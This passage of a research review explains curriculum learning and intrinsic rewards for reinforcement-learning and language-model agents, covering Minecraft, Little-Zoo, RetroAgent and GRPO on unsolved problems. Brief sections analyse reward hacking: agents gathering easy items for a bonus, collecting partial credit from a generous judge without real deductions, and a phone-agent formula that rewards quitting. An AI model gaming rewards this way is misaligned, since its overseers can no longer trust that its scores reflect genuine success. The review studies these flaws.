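The bonus rewards the agent for obtaining items regardless of the current request. The first copy of an item in an episode earns 0.5, the second 0.25, the third 0.125 and so on, with each amount multiplied by a weight. A copy counts only if the agent now has more of that item than at any earlier time in the episode, so dropping an item and picking it up again earns nothing.

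Without the bonus, an agent that happens to make a furnace gets a reward only if the current request is for a furnace. When requests are chosen at random, only about one in a hundred is. The bonus rewards the agent whenever it makes a furnace by accident, so it can first learn to make furnaces and later learn to make them on request.

However, a bonus for all items competes with the reward for fulfilling the request. The best weight for this version was 0.05, so the agent earned 0.025 for the first copy of an item. Collecting 40 different items would then earn as much as fulfilling the request. When the request is for something difficult, the agent may earn more by gathering easy items it already knows how to get.

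In the improved version, an item earns a bonus only while the agent's success rate on requests for it is below 10%. If the rate falls below 10% again, the bonus returns. Easy items no longer distract the agent, so Kanitscheider and colleagues were able to raise the weight to 0.5. This change took the agent from 43 items to about 70.

### Cycles of forgetting with one-way progress

With one-way progress, the number of learned items repeatedly fell sharply and then recovered. Kanitscheider and colleagues explain the cycle using saplings, which are found on the surface. If an agent that has learned to mine underground gets slightly better at finding saplings, the curriculum requests them more often. The agent then spends more time on the surface and gets better at obtaining other items there, which leads to still more surface requests. Meanwhile, the agent forgets how to obtain underground items,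 but one-way progress scores a decline as zero, so the curriculum doesn't respond by requesting those items more often.

Only 24 of the 107 items come from the surface, so the agent loses most of its skills in such a phase. After 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, the curriculum detects improvements on underground items again, and the agent recovers quickly. This speed suggests that the network had kept much of what it needed for these tasks. In the two-maze example, by contrast, the agent has to relearn a forgotten route from scratch.

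Two-way progress prevented the cycles. Once the agent began to get worse at obtaining underground items, their learning-progress scores rose and the curriculum requested them more often. Occasional practice was enough to maintain old skills. This is unusually direct evidence that the treatment of declines caused the cycles, because the two versions differ in nothing else. Each version was run only once, but the collapse happened many times within the one-way run.

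Kanitscheider and colleagues conclude that the two-way curriculum avoids detachment. That holds for skills the agent has lost recently, but the score registers a loss only temporarily. If a success rate suddenly drops from 60% to zero, the difference between the two averages, before the conversion with f, peaks at 22 percentage points after 1,250 steps and is practically zero after 12,500. If the agent hasn't recovered the skill by then, the curriculum treats the item like one the agent has never obtained. The exploration bonus remains available because it depends on the current success rate, not on how that rate is changing.

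### Why progress can't produce a first success

The exploration bonus doesn't help with an item whose score is stuck at zero, because the agent gets the bonus only once it has the item. The first success has to come by chance or through skills the agent learned for other items.

Minecraft makes such accidents fairly likely once the agent has the right materials. In this version of the game, crafting an item takes a single action, and the software blocks crafting actions that are impossible at that moment. An agent that often carries the ingredients for an iron pickaxe will probably make one eventually, even when asked for something else. The bonus rewards the agent for gathering unfamiliar materials. The curriculum also helps indirectly, because an agent that practises an item is more often able to make the items that depend on it.

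If no easier task leads to the first success, the score can stay at zero indefinitely. Because an agent may have no success on the final task at first, Matiisen and colleagues designed their curriculum to aim for high scores across all tasks instead of only the last one. In one test, an agent had to cross four rooms separated by walls and lava in Minecraft. It made no progress when it practised only this task. It learned to reach the target with a curriculum that included four easier versions, but the researchers had to design those versions themselves.

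An agent may also be wrong to stop practising a task because it has made no measured progress. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) describe an agent that has learned to handle delicate objects but has never managed to peel an egg. Its learning progress on peeling is zero, but it may just need more attempts. They suggest that a language model could recognise this from the agent's other skills.

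Other researchers estimate progress differently. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues train a language-model agent to predict its own progress across many goals. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) proposes measuring success on a task after the agent has had a chance to adapt to it, which could reveal improvements that don't show in its immediate performance. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) and *SynAct* (2026) both point out that language models trained on pass-or-fail tasks have the same problem.

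### Which items stayed at zero

For the best run, Kanitscheider and colleagues report 82 items with a success rate above 5%, four with a lower rate and 27 at zero. These add up to 113 instead of 107, probably because the requests included six more items that turned out to be impossible to obtain. If the 27 include these six, 21 obtainable items stayed at zero.

The agent learned all surface and stone items, most iron and redstone items, half of the gold items and a few diamond items. The items it failed to learn must therefore be mainly gold and diamond items, along with some made from iron or redstone. They probably also included the block of lapis lazuli, the only item in its group.

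Most gold and diamond items, such as a golden hoe or diamond leggings, are end products that no other item on the list requires. They also take a lot of rare material, such as nine ingots for a gold block or seven diamonds for diamond leggings. So most of the items at zero were probably difficult final goals, not necessary subgoals that blocked everything after them.

The curriculum's neglect of unsolved items also did no visible harm. Every item the agent learned with any other method was among the 82. Random choice gave the unsolved items about eight times as much practice but produced no successes that the curriculum missed. This comparison covers 50,000 training steps, or about 860 million of the agent's time steps, so it can't rule out that random choice would eventually have reached some of the missing items.

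### The same curriculum in other games

Zhang and colleagues tested the learning-progress curriculum without an exploration bonus in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They used 15 basic skills, 90 repetitive variants such as collecting eight pieces of coal instead of one, and 1,023 tasks on which the agent always failed. Over ten runs, the agent learned a median of 3 of the 15 basic skills with random choice and 9 with two-way progress. The threshold was 20% instead of 5%.

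Learning progress can therefore work without a bonus when learning each skill makes the next one learnable. But the test favoured the curriculum, because an agent choosing tasks at random spent about 91% of its practice on impossible ones. The benefit was much smaller in BabyAI, a grid world with tasks of up to five consecutive instructions. Of 1,364 tasks, the agent learned four with the curriculum and one with random choice.

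The Crafter experiment showed another way a curriculum can neglect necessary skills. The agent made real progress on the repetitive variants, so the curriculum kept assigning them. Zhang and colleagues then used the language model GPT-3 to judge which tasks were interesting, given what the agent could already do, and divided the weight of the others by 1,000. With this filter, the agent learned 14 of the 15 basic skills. At least five of the six skills it missed without the filter were therefore learnable in the same training time, but the agent had practiced tasks on which progress was easier instead.

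A simpler curriculum did significantly better than learning progress in Crafter. *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the Crafter results with its own software, then tested a rule that gives each task a weight of p·(1 − p), where p is the current success rate. Tasks with a 50% success rate therefore get the most practice. The rule would keep selecting the jungle planks, whose 20% success rate gives them a weight of 0.16, but this weakness evidently mattered little in Crafter. It also gives unsolved tasks a weight of zero, so it has the same difficulty with first successes as learning progress.

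In the dungeon game NetHack, both rules sped up learning at first but led to lower final scores than random choice. Neither clearly beat random choice in Procgen, a collection of small games, or in Neural MMO, a simulation with many agents. In all three environments, the curriculum chose among randomly generated levels or maps, not skills. Sullivan and colleagues suspect that such choices have little influence on difficulty in complex games. The results show that the method doesn't transfer automatically, but the experiments didn't test whether it helps agents through a chain of necessary skills.

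### Learning progress as a reward for single steps

Learning Progress Monitoring, the method by Hou and colleagues that did well in the noisy version of Mountain Car, does not need the list of tasks or the test of success that a curriculum requires. It uses a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next observation. At each step, it compares this model's current error with a second network's estimate of the error before the latest update. Both values are logarithms of the mean squared error. The algorithm stores each new error from the dynamics model, with the observation and action, in a short queue. After a fixed number of steps, both networks train again. The second network learns from the errors in the queue, which the dynamics model made before this update, so its estimates describe the previous version of the model.

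The logarithm makes the reward depend on the relative improvement. Halving the error gives a reward of 0.69, whether the error falls from 0.4 to 0.2 or from 0.04 to 0.02.

Hou and colleagues prove that the seemingly simpler method of comparing the current dynamics model with an old copy on the same observation can give a negative reward even when the model has gained information. Under simplifying assumptions, an averaged reward is always at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and it is zero when the gain is zero. Hou and colleagues describe this reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, but that is too strong, because a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the two rise and fall together.

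The tests show a clear benefit when there is noise. In the simplest test, an image of the digit 0 always led to the same image, while an image of the digit 1 led to a random image of another digit. The rewards for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 steps. A competing method that estimates the noise and subtracts it took about 400 steps. Until then, it rewarded the two transitions differently, which could temporarily draw an agent to the random images.

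In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 possible positions, the agent visited 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still produced random pictures. Both were the best results of any method. Hou and colleagues write that their agent also did best in the maze without noise, but their average of 1,347.6 over all three conditions implies that it visited about 1,269 positions without noise, fewer than another method's 1,276.

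They also compared the methods on three Atari games, each with and without random pictures as noise. Learning Progress Monitoring scored highest in four of the six cases. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose slightly in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that did best in Space Invaders without noise scored zero with it. All three games give points frequently, though, so an agent can improve without completing a long series of unrewarded steps.

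There is less reason to expect an advantage in hard places, because better predictions don't imply better skills. Suppose the agent has to jump over a gap and falls in every time. The dynamics model may soon predict the fall perfectly, and the reward then drops to zero even though the agent still can't make the jump. The agent has to reach the other side before there is anything new to predict.

In a small maze without noise, where the agent had to get past deadly lava to reach its goal, Learning Progress Monitoring, which rewards learning progress, did about as well as a prediction-error bonus. Both did much better than the other methods.

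The other experiment used Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND. Its intrinsic reward had been fading as it ran out of new things to learn, then rose sharply when it entered an unfamiliar area at about 20 million steps. The increase can't explain how the agent got there, because it came after the agent arrived, but it may have encouraged the agent to return. Earlier rewards may have helped the agent reach the area. However, reaching a first score sooner doesn't show that the agent could save its keys for the final doors, where most RND agents had failed.

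## A language-model agent that predicts its own learning progress

The Minecraft curriculum measured success on each item separately, so an item the agent had never obtained showed no progress and got little practice. MAGELLAN, developed by Gaven and colleagues, instead predicts progress from the text of a goal. If an agent is getting better at growing cows, its predicted success at growing lions can rise too, before it has ever grown one. This can give value to a goal the agent has never achieved, but only while the agent is still improving at similar goals. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards failed attempts for partial progress. This reward works even if every attempt fails, but it depends on a judge that can be wrong.

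### How the predictor works

The agent is a small language model. It reads an instruction and a description of a scene, chooses actions, and gets a reward of 1 if it carries out the instruction and 0 if it doesn't.

The predictor uses the same language model with its own set of trainable extra weights. It reads the goal, and a small added network turns the model's internal representation into an estimated success probability, C(g). Its training data are the agent's 5,000 most recent attempts, each stored as a goal g and an outcome r of 1 or 0. Training reduces the error

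error = −r·log C(g) − (1 − r)·log(1 − C(g)),

and uses recent attempts more often than old ones. If the agent achieves a goal, an earlier estimate of 0.1 gives an error of 2.3, and an estimate of 0.9 gives only 0.1. Each correction also shifts the estimates for other goals that the model represents in a similar way.

To estimate the agent's past ability, the algorithm keeps the predictor's weights from its last 100 updates. Learning progress is the difference between the newest and the oldest version:

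progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_old(g)|.

The agent doesn't have to attempt g for either estimate. Like the two-way score in Minecraft, this formula counts declines as well as improvements.

The algorithm picks the next goal at random with probability ε, and otherwise in proportion to each goal's estimated progress. During training, ε falls from 1 to 0.2, so at least a fifth of goals are still picked at random.

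### The goals in Little-Zoo

Gaven and colleagues built a text environment called Little-Zoo, in which a goal combines an instruction with the objects in the scene. To grow a plant, the agent has to bring water to a seed. It can then grow a baby herbivore by feeding it the plant, and a baby carnivore by feeding it the grown herbivore. Each of these steps is a necessary subgoal for the next.

There are about 20 million possible goals, from which Gaven and colleagues drew 25,000:

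| Kind of goal | Approximate number | Fewest actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 20,000 | – |
| Grasp an object | 4,000 | 2 |
| Grow a plant | 800 | 4 |
| Grow a herbivore | 160 | 7 |
| Grow a carnivore | 30 | 10 |

Many impossible goals look almost the same as possible ones. "Grow lion" is possible in a scene with water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion, but not if the water is missing.

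Measuring progress with separate tests is impractical for this many goals. Testing each goal once takes 25,000 attempts, so an agent that did this after every 1,000 training attempts would make 25 times as many test attempts as training attempts. Estimating progress from the training attempts alone doesn't work well either, because 500,000 attempts spread evenly across the goals give each one only 20.

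### Which goals the agent mastered

Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of choosing goals, in eight runs of 500,000 attempts each. The first chose goals at random. The second measured progress on each goal from the agent's last 100 attempts at it. The third measured progress for five groups of goals that the researchers had defined, one for each row of the table.

Among the methods without these groups, only MAGELLAN reached a success rate of at least 90% on all four kinds of possible goals. The agent that measured each goal separately never mastered carnivores. On goals it hadn't trained on, its success rate, averaged over training, was 98% for grasping, 78% for plants, 34% for herbivores and zero for carnivores.

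The method with predefined groups learned faster than MAGELLAN. When exploring at random, it picks a group first, so one random choice in five is a carnivore goal, compared with about one in 800 for MAGELLAN. The groups also put all the impossible goals together, so the algorithm can easily ignore them. MAGELLAN had to learn from successes and failures to distinguish the carnivore goals and the impossible goals from the rest.

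### Value for a goal the agent has never achieved

Suppose the agent is learning to grow herbivores, and its estimate for each of these 160 goals has risen from 0.10 to 0.40. It has never grown a carnivore, but its estimates for the 30 carnivore goals have risen from 0.02 to 0.08 because they are similar to the herbivore goals. If nothing else has changed, carnivore goals get about 3% of all practice. If their progress were measured separately, it would be zero, and they would get only about 0.02% of practice, all from random choice.

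The experiment offers some evidence that this happens. Gaven and colleagues mapped the predictor's internal representations at several points in one run. Once the agent had mastered grasping, herbivore and carnivore goals were still mixed with the impossible ones. After it had also mastered plants, the herbivore and carnivore goals formed their own cluster, almost separate from the impossible goals and close to goals with high predicted success. The agent also moved on to herbivores soon after plants, while the agent with separate measurements tended to get stuck on one kind of goal before moving to the next.

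This doesn't prove that generalisation led to the first success. A fifth of the practice was random, and those attempts could have produced the first grown herbivore. Generalisation would then only have raised the learning progress the agent predicted for the other 159 goals. To find out, researchers could record how often the agent chose each kind of goal before it first succeeded at a goal of that kind.

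Generalisation can also produce wrong predictions. If the predictor is too optimistic about an impossible goal, the agent wastes some attempts, but their failures correct the estimate. If the predictor treats a possible goal as impossible, the agent stops choosing it and gets little evidence that the prediction is wrong. Only random choice can correct this mistake, and once ε has fallen to 0.2, random choice selects a carnivore goal about once in 4,000 attempts.

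Something like this may have happened in a variant where acting and predicting shared the same extra weights. Its predictor classed carnivore goals as impossible, and the agent never mastered them. The failures could also have caused the predictions, since sharing weights slowed learning in general, and a predictor trained only on failures would reasonably predict more of them. In another variant, the predictor used the language model's original representations without further training, and the agent did not progress beyond plant goals. General knowledge of language was evidently not enough to identify which goals were similar in the relevant way.

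A third risk is that the formula treats any change in the estimate as a change in the agent's ability. At the start of training, the predictor gives every goal a success probability of about 0.5. As it learns that impossible goals always fail, their estimates drop towards zero, which counts as progress of up to 0.5 even though the agent is no better at them. Choosing goals almost entirely at random in this phase limits the damage.

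Conversely, Gaven and colleagues found that the predictor overestimated success on carnivore goals outside the training set, with an average error of 0.30. If such an overestimate doesn't change over time, the predicted learning progress is zero and the goal looks finished.

### When the goals change

In another test, Gaven and colleagues trained one agent with MAGELLAN and, at ten different points 50,000 attempts apart, replaced all its goals with unfamiliar combinations of the same kinds. From each point, they continued training for another 50,000 attempts with each of the four methods.

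At the first change, the agent had mastered grasping and plants but was no longer making progress on anything. MAGELLAN had no progress to generalise, so it had no advantage over random choice or separate measurements. The method with predefined groups found the next learnable goals sooner.

At the next three changes, the agent was still learning to grow carnivores. With MAGELLAN, it treated the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones, kept practising them, and did as well as with the method that used predefined groups. By the last six changes, the agent had learned almost everything. Its success rate stayed high with MAGELLAN and the predefined groups, but fell with the other two methods and did not recover.

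The first change shows the approach's main limit. An agent that has just mastered plants is better prepared than ever to grow herbivores, but the progress score no longer reflects this once the agent's success on plants levels off.

### Judging whether a goal is within reach

One alternative is to ask which skills a goal requires and whether the agent already has them. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, had a language model answer the first part before training. For each task m, it named a few other tasks s whose mastery would suggest that m is ready for practice, and gave each a weight E. The curriculum then calculates

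feasibility(m) = E₀(m) + Σ E(s, m)·P(s),

where P(s) is the agent's current success rate on s and E₀ is the weight for learning m from scratch. The weights add up to 1. Unlike learning progress, this score stays high after the agent has mastered the earlier tasks. In one run, the task of collecting 64 pieces of wood became a priority once the agent could collect 32, although it had never collected 64.

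The language model also estimated how much each task, once learned, would help with others, and the curriculum gave more weight to progress on useful tasks. Pappalardo and colleagues tested both additions in Craftax, a survival game similar to Crafter, where a separate network played the game. After about 1.5 billion steps, the agent reached the dungeon in 44% of attempts, collected 64 pieces of wood in 17% and placed a furnace in 79%. With learning progress alone, the figures were 2%, 0% and 0%.

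The comparison exaggerates the weakness of learning progress, because only the target task counted towards the objective. Until the agent made progress on the target, the simpler curriculum had no basis for preferring any other task. Most of the gain also came from the usefulness estimates. Without them, no method had any success on the wood or furnace task at the end of training, even with the feasibility score. When all 256 tasks counted equally, the two curricula performed about equally well.

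A well-chosen goal can still be hard to learn. Carta, Gaven and colleagues (2025) point out in *HERAKLES* that when each goal is learned separately, the training needed grows quickly with the number of skills the goal combines. Their agent can use a mastered goal as a single step towards a harder one. Reusing skills may also matter for the curriculum. When Pappalardo and colleagues let their agent reuse learned behaviour in a similar way, the language model's estimates raised the agent's final success rate across all tasks from 25.5% to 31.3%.

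### Rewarding partial progress in failed attempts

RetroAgent changes the reward instead of the choice of tasks. After each attempt, the language model reviews what it did and estimates the share of subtasks it completed, φ. In an online shop, for example, the subtasks are searching, filtering, selecting an item and buying it. The intrinsic reward is

r_int = max(0, φ − Φ),

where Φ is the highest average success rate that any earlier group of eight attempts at the same task achieved. If two of eight attempts succeeded in the best group so far, Φ is 0.25, and a failed attempt with half its subtasks completed earns 0.25. Once a group succeeds half the time, the same attempt earns nothing.

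The threshold depends on complete successes, not on the best partial progress so far. On a task the agent has never solved, Φ stays at zero and an attempt that gets halfway earns 0.5 every time. Zhang and colleagues say their reward encourages improvement instead of repeated partial behaviour, but on unsolved tasks the agent can earn it without improving. One advantage is that the reward for reaching a hard intermediate step doesn't run out before the agent gets past it, whereas a novelty bonus can.

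Zhang and colleagues combined this reward with a memory of written lessons from earlier attempts. They compared the resulting method, RetroAgent, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a standard training method that reinforces attempts that did better than their group's average. The table shows success rates for Qwen-2.5-7B, averaged over three runs. In one version of RetroAgent, the model reviews its attempts without special training, and in the other it also trains as a judge.

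| Environment | GRPO | RetroAgent, untrained judge | RetroAgent, trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 77.3% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.9% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 11.2% | 32.6% | 38.3% |
| MineSweeper | 39.3% | 47.9% | 48.2% |

The reward for partial progress accounts for only part of these gains. In a separate test on WebShop, changing how GRPO adds up rewards over the steps of an attempt raised its success rate from 66.9% to 74.7%, and adding the intrinsic reward raised it to 79.7%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the judged progress with plain success or failure, the rate was 75.0%, so judging partial progress seems to add about five percentage points. They don't report results separately for tasks the agent had never solved, so it is unclear how many of those the reward made solvable.

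### When the judge of progress is wrong

If the judge is generous, the agent can learn to collect partial credit. Under the instructions for judging MineSweeper, the model should give credit for any positive sign, even in a lost game. The agent completes one subtask by making two correctly formatted moves, another by opening more than a tenth of the board, a third by trying a corner, and a fourth by showing any pattern in its moves. An agent that does all this and then hits a mine scores 0.67, for four of six subtasks, even if it has made no correct deductions.

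The task reward for success is 10 and the intrinsic reward is at most 1, but this gap doesn't limit the effect of such errors when all eight attempts fail. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the spread within the group. If all eight attempts have the same length and seven get the same reward, the eighth gets the same reinforcement whether it leads by 10 points or by 0.1. On tasks the agent can't solve, a small error in the judged score can therefore affect training as much as a real success would.

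The judge also has the least help on unsolved tasks. The untrained version works better when it can compare an attempt with one that had the opposite outcome, but an unsolved task has no successful attempt to compare with. When the trained version correctly predicts whether an attempt succeeded, it receives that attempt's task reward. This reward is zero for a failed attempt, so the judge receives nothing for recognising a failure, and unsolved tasks give it no training.

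Zhang and colleagues found that the untrained judge became steadily less accurate as the agent improved. The trained judge's accuracy dipped at first and then recovered. *RetroAgent* checks the progress scores themselves only against scores from another language model, GPT-4o, which could make some of the same mistakes.

Other research gives mixed evidence on how serious the problem is. *StraTA* (2026) also lets an agent judge its own steps, and used GPT-5.5 to check 200 attempts in each of two environments. Most were fully reliable, and the check confirmed no case in which the agent only appeared to make progress. But *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026) found that neither prompting nor training on final outcomes reliably taught models to assess their progress. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), keeping judges reliable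 while an agent trains against them for a long time is an open problem.

Even a perfect judge can't correct a badly designed formula. For agents that operate a phone, *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) uses the reward

½ · (subgoals reached / subgoals necessary) + ½ · (subgoals necessary / steps taken).

The second half of the formula is meant to discourage detours. On a task with four necessary subgoals, an agent that reaches all of them in eight steps earns 0.75. Taken literally, the formula gives a reward of 1 to an agent that quits after two steps without reaching any subgoal. Capping the second fraction at 1 would lower this to 0.5, which is still more than an agent earns for reaching one subgoal in eight steps. The method also rates every step separately, which may counteract the incentive to give up.

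### Model sizes

Neither method has results on a frontier model. Gaven and colleagues used Flan-T5 with 248 million parameters and advise against applying their findings to real-world learning. Zhang and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They also used a 14-billion-parameter model on WebShop, which raised RetroAgent's success rate by less than two percentage points. Molinaro, August, Perszyk and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, studied how larger models such as GPT-5 choose their own goals, but did not train them on learning progress.

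## Training language models on problems they never solve

Developers often train language models on mathematics or programming by letting the model attempt each problem several times and checking the answers automatically. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. This training usually has no intrinsic reward, but it resembles the earlier cases. The model learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails, much as the Minecraft agent showed no learning progress on an item it had never obtained. In the simplest version of this training, the model still attempts such a problem as often as any other.

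### Why eight failures teach nothing

GRPO and similar methods compare each rollout, or complete attempt, with a group of rollouts on the same problem. The advantage of rollout i is its reward rᵢ minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

Training then moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σ Aᵢ · ∇log π(yᵢ),

where π(yᵢ) is the probability that the model writes the text of rollout i, and ∇log π(yᵢ) is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. A positive advantage makes the text more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

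If all eight rollouts in a group fail, every reward is 0 and so is every advantage, which is the reward minus the group average. The group then adds nothing to the policy gradient, so a solution with one slip in the last line is treated the same as nonsense. If one rollout succeeds, the average is 0.125. The successful rollout has an advantage of 0.875 and each failed one has −0.125, so training makes the correct solution more likely. Standard GRPO also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which raises 0.875 to 2.65 but leaves zero advantages at zero. If all eight rollouts succeed, every advantage is again zero, so the group has the same effect on training as one in which all eight fail.

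A low success rate slows learning but doesn't stop it. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about one group in 13 contains a success. At 0.1%, about one in 125 does. Training on other problems can also make a first success more or less likely, because it changes the model's parameters.

Groups without a success are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a large mathematics collection, and it failed every attempt on more than half of the problems. The share depends on the model and the problems. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the model failed all eight attempts on 823 of 5,584 problems (15%) from MATH, an older collection. Some training software discards such groups to save computing time. Discarding them is closer to abandonment in the earlier sense, although the groups are removed by a filter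 rather than by the model's policy.

### Rewarding variety doesn't produce solutions

Qu and colleagues collected problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. In a later test, the model solved these problems in 0.57% of attempts on average, so at least some of them were within its ability. A problem with that success rate has a 48% chance of remaining unsolved after 128 attempts.

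Qu and colleagues first tried to make the model explore more. One run added an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for keeping its choice of the next word varied and is the nearest thing to an intrinsic reward in these experiments. The model solved hardly any more problems, and its choices soon became so random that it never recovered. Another run allowed larger updates towards rare successful solutions, with much the same result. They explain that a single update can't make a long, unlikely solution probable. It mainly lowers the model's confidence in the words it would otherwise have chosen. In a solution thousands of words long, one bad random choice can also spoil everything after it.

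They then changed the goal from solving a problem on each attempt to solving it at least once in k attempts, a measure called pass@k. Performance got worse as k increased, even though the change should favour varied attempts, since only one has to be right. If no attempt in the group succeeds, every attempt still gets zero reward. If one succeeds, the failed attempts get part of the credit for trying something different. When one of eight attempts succeeds and k = 4, each failure gets 43% as much reward as the success. When k = 8, all eight get the same reward, so the reward no longer distinguishes the correct attempt from the failures.

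### Easy problems that slow down hard ones

Another possibility is that skills from easier problems carry over. Qu and colleagues mixed 256 hard problems with easy ones that the model initially solved about 30% of the time. In some runs, they also showed the model the beginning of a correct solution to each hard problem. The table shows how well each trained model solved the hard problems without seeing any of the solution.

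| Training problems | Success per attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.6% | 7.4% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% |
| Hard, with partial solutions | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard, with partial solutions, and 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| Hard, with partial solutions, and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% |

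Training on the hard problems alone worked better than expected from the model's 128 failures. A few lucky successes were apparently enough for the model to start learning on many of them. Adding easy problems reduced the gain, and adding 1,000 removed most of the improvement in success per attempt. With 1,000 easy problems, the model still solved about as many problems at least once in 16 attempts as it did with 256, but it solved them less reliably.

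Part of this loss may be dilution. If every run had the same number of training steps, the hard problems made up only a fifth of the practice when Qu and colleagues added 1,000 easy ones. A smaller experiment, which paired one hard problem with one easy one, suggests that dilution isn't the whole explanation. The easy problem's wording was either similar to the hard one's or as different as possible. The model learned the hard problem much more slowly with the dissimilar easy problem than with the similar one, although both diluted the practice equally and were equally easy at the start. *POPE* is inconsistent about whether the similar problem was better or worse than no easy problem.

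Qu and colleagues attribute the delay to ray interference, an effect that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues had described in reinforcement learning generally in *Ray Interference* (2019). The effect requires that improving at one task makes the agent worse at another, which can happen when both use the same network. It also requires that the agent learns a task faster when it already succeeds at it more often, which happens because its own successes supply the training data.

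Schaul and colleagues worked out the consequences for an agent with two tasks, two possible actions and one shared parameter. If a is the success rate on the first task and b the success rate on the second, then b changes at the rate

2·b²(1 − b)² − a(1 − a)·b(1 − b).

The first term is what the agent learns from the second task, and the other is the damage done by learning the first task. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.05, a rises at a rate of 0.113 while b falls at 0.007. Once the agent has mastered the first task, the damage stops and b can rise again. But if b is still 0.05, it rises at only 0.0045, about 28 times more slowly than it would from 0.5, and if b is 0 it doesn't rise at all.

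The network therefore learns its tasks one after another, with long plateaus in between, even when learning them together would be faster. In tests with eight tasks, each plateau lasted far longer than the one before. The plateaus disappeared when every task had its own parameters or when the training data no longer depended on the agent's current skill. Schaul and colleagues add that a curriculum based on recent learning progress makes the effect worse, because it gives more practice to tasks that are already improving.

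Ray interference fits the delays that Qu and colleagues observed, but the success rates alone don't prove it. Comparing the parameter changes needed for each problem would show directly whether they conflict. The easy problems also improved results on AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, where the model trained only on hard problems solved 49.6% and the one also trained on 1,000 easy problems solved 61.9%. A developer who wants the best average score might therefore reasonably accept slower learning on the hardest problems.

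### Showing the model part of a solution

The partial solutions in the table came from people or other outside sources. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues chose the shortest of several beginnings of a solution from which the original model could reach the right answer at least once. They gave the model this beginning with an instruction to continue from it, and mixed in an equal number of the same problems without guidance. They rewarded the model only for what it wrote afterwards and never trained it to reproduce the given text.

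On hard problems alone, guidance raised the success rate per attempt by only two percentage points, but it raised the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts by almost ten points. Its effect on the success rate per attempt was much larger when easy problems were present. With 1,000 easy problems, the rate was 14.0% with guidance and 2.2% without. This would be expected under ray interference, because guidance lets the model solve some hard problems while it is still learning the easy ones.

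Without guidance, the model has to produce the opening steps itself. Qu and colleagues think it can because models often go back over earlier steps while reasoning, and a model that has restated and checked the given steps is more likely to produce similar ones unaided. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the guidance. It then solved more of the guided problems but did worse on the unguided ones, as their explanation predicts.

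Training the model to copy the complete solutions was much less effective. The model solved the hard problems in only 2.0% of attempts, and its score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference between the style of human solutions and the model's own way of reasoning.

### Solution prefixes and archived states

Starting from part of a solution resembles Go-Explore's return to an archived state, because in both cases the learner starts from a point it would rarely reach by itself and can discover what works from there. Qu and colleagues mention the similarity but note that their method steers the model with instructions instead of resetting it to a saved state.

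A larger difference is that Go-Explore starts from an archive of places the agent has reached without knowing the way to the goal, whereas a solution prefix comes from someone who has already found the way. The prefix therefore replaces much of the search. Training from a prefix is more like Go-Explore's second phase, which trains from a recorded success, and has no counterpart to the first phase, which has to find that success. An archive for mathematics would also need a way to recognise progress, because half a proof can look promising and lead nowhere, while a new room in Pitfall is clearly a new place.

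Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, come closer to an archive because they take the prefixes from the model's own successes. For each hard problem, they let the original model try until it found one correct solution. They then trained it on the original problems and on versions that began with part of that solution. On five problems, they also tested prefixes of different lengths and found that the model's success rate stayed near zero until the prefix included a key step, then jumped. Such a step acts as a necessary subgoal, at least for the kind of solution the model was following.

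This method reached the same reward on its training problems twice as fast as the best alternative, which first trained the model to copy its successful solutions, even counting the compute used to find those solutions. The final reward was about three times as high. Training only on prefixed problems also improved performance on the original ones, and the trained model often used a different approach from the one in the prefix.

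However, the model still has to find each complete solution by luck. If one attempt in a million succeeds, finding a solution takes a million attempts on average. Go-Explore avoids most of these attempts by saving each lucky step, as in the highway example. Setlur and colleagues run the full search once and then reuse the result.

### Easier problems that unlocked a hard task

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), Prakash and Buvanesh found that easier problems can help when the model has no successes at all. They gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a list of connections in a star-shaped network, and the model had to find the path from the centre to a given end point. In the hard version, ten branches lead out from the centre, and each path is ten nodes long.

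Training on this version produced no successes, even with three methods that should help when rewards are rare. Two of them reward each step that makes a correct answer more likely, which they estimate by completing the solution several times from before and after the step. If every completion fails, the step earns nothing. The third favours getting at least one correct answer among several attempts, and its training became unstable. When Prakash and Buvanesh had stronger models complete the solutions, many steps earned a reward, but the trained model still learned nothing and often repeated the same words or characters. Rewarding more steps is evidently not enough if the rewards don't suit what the model can do.

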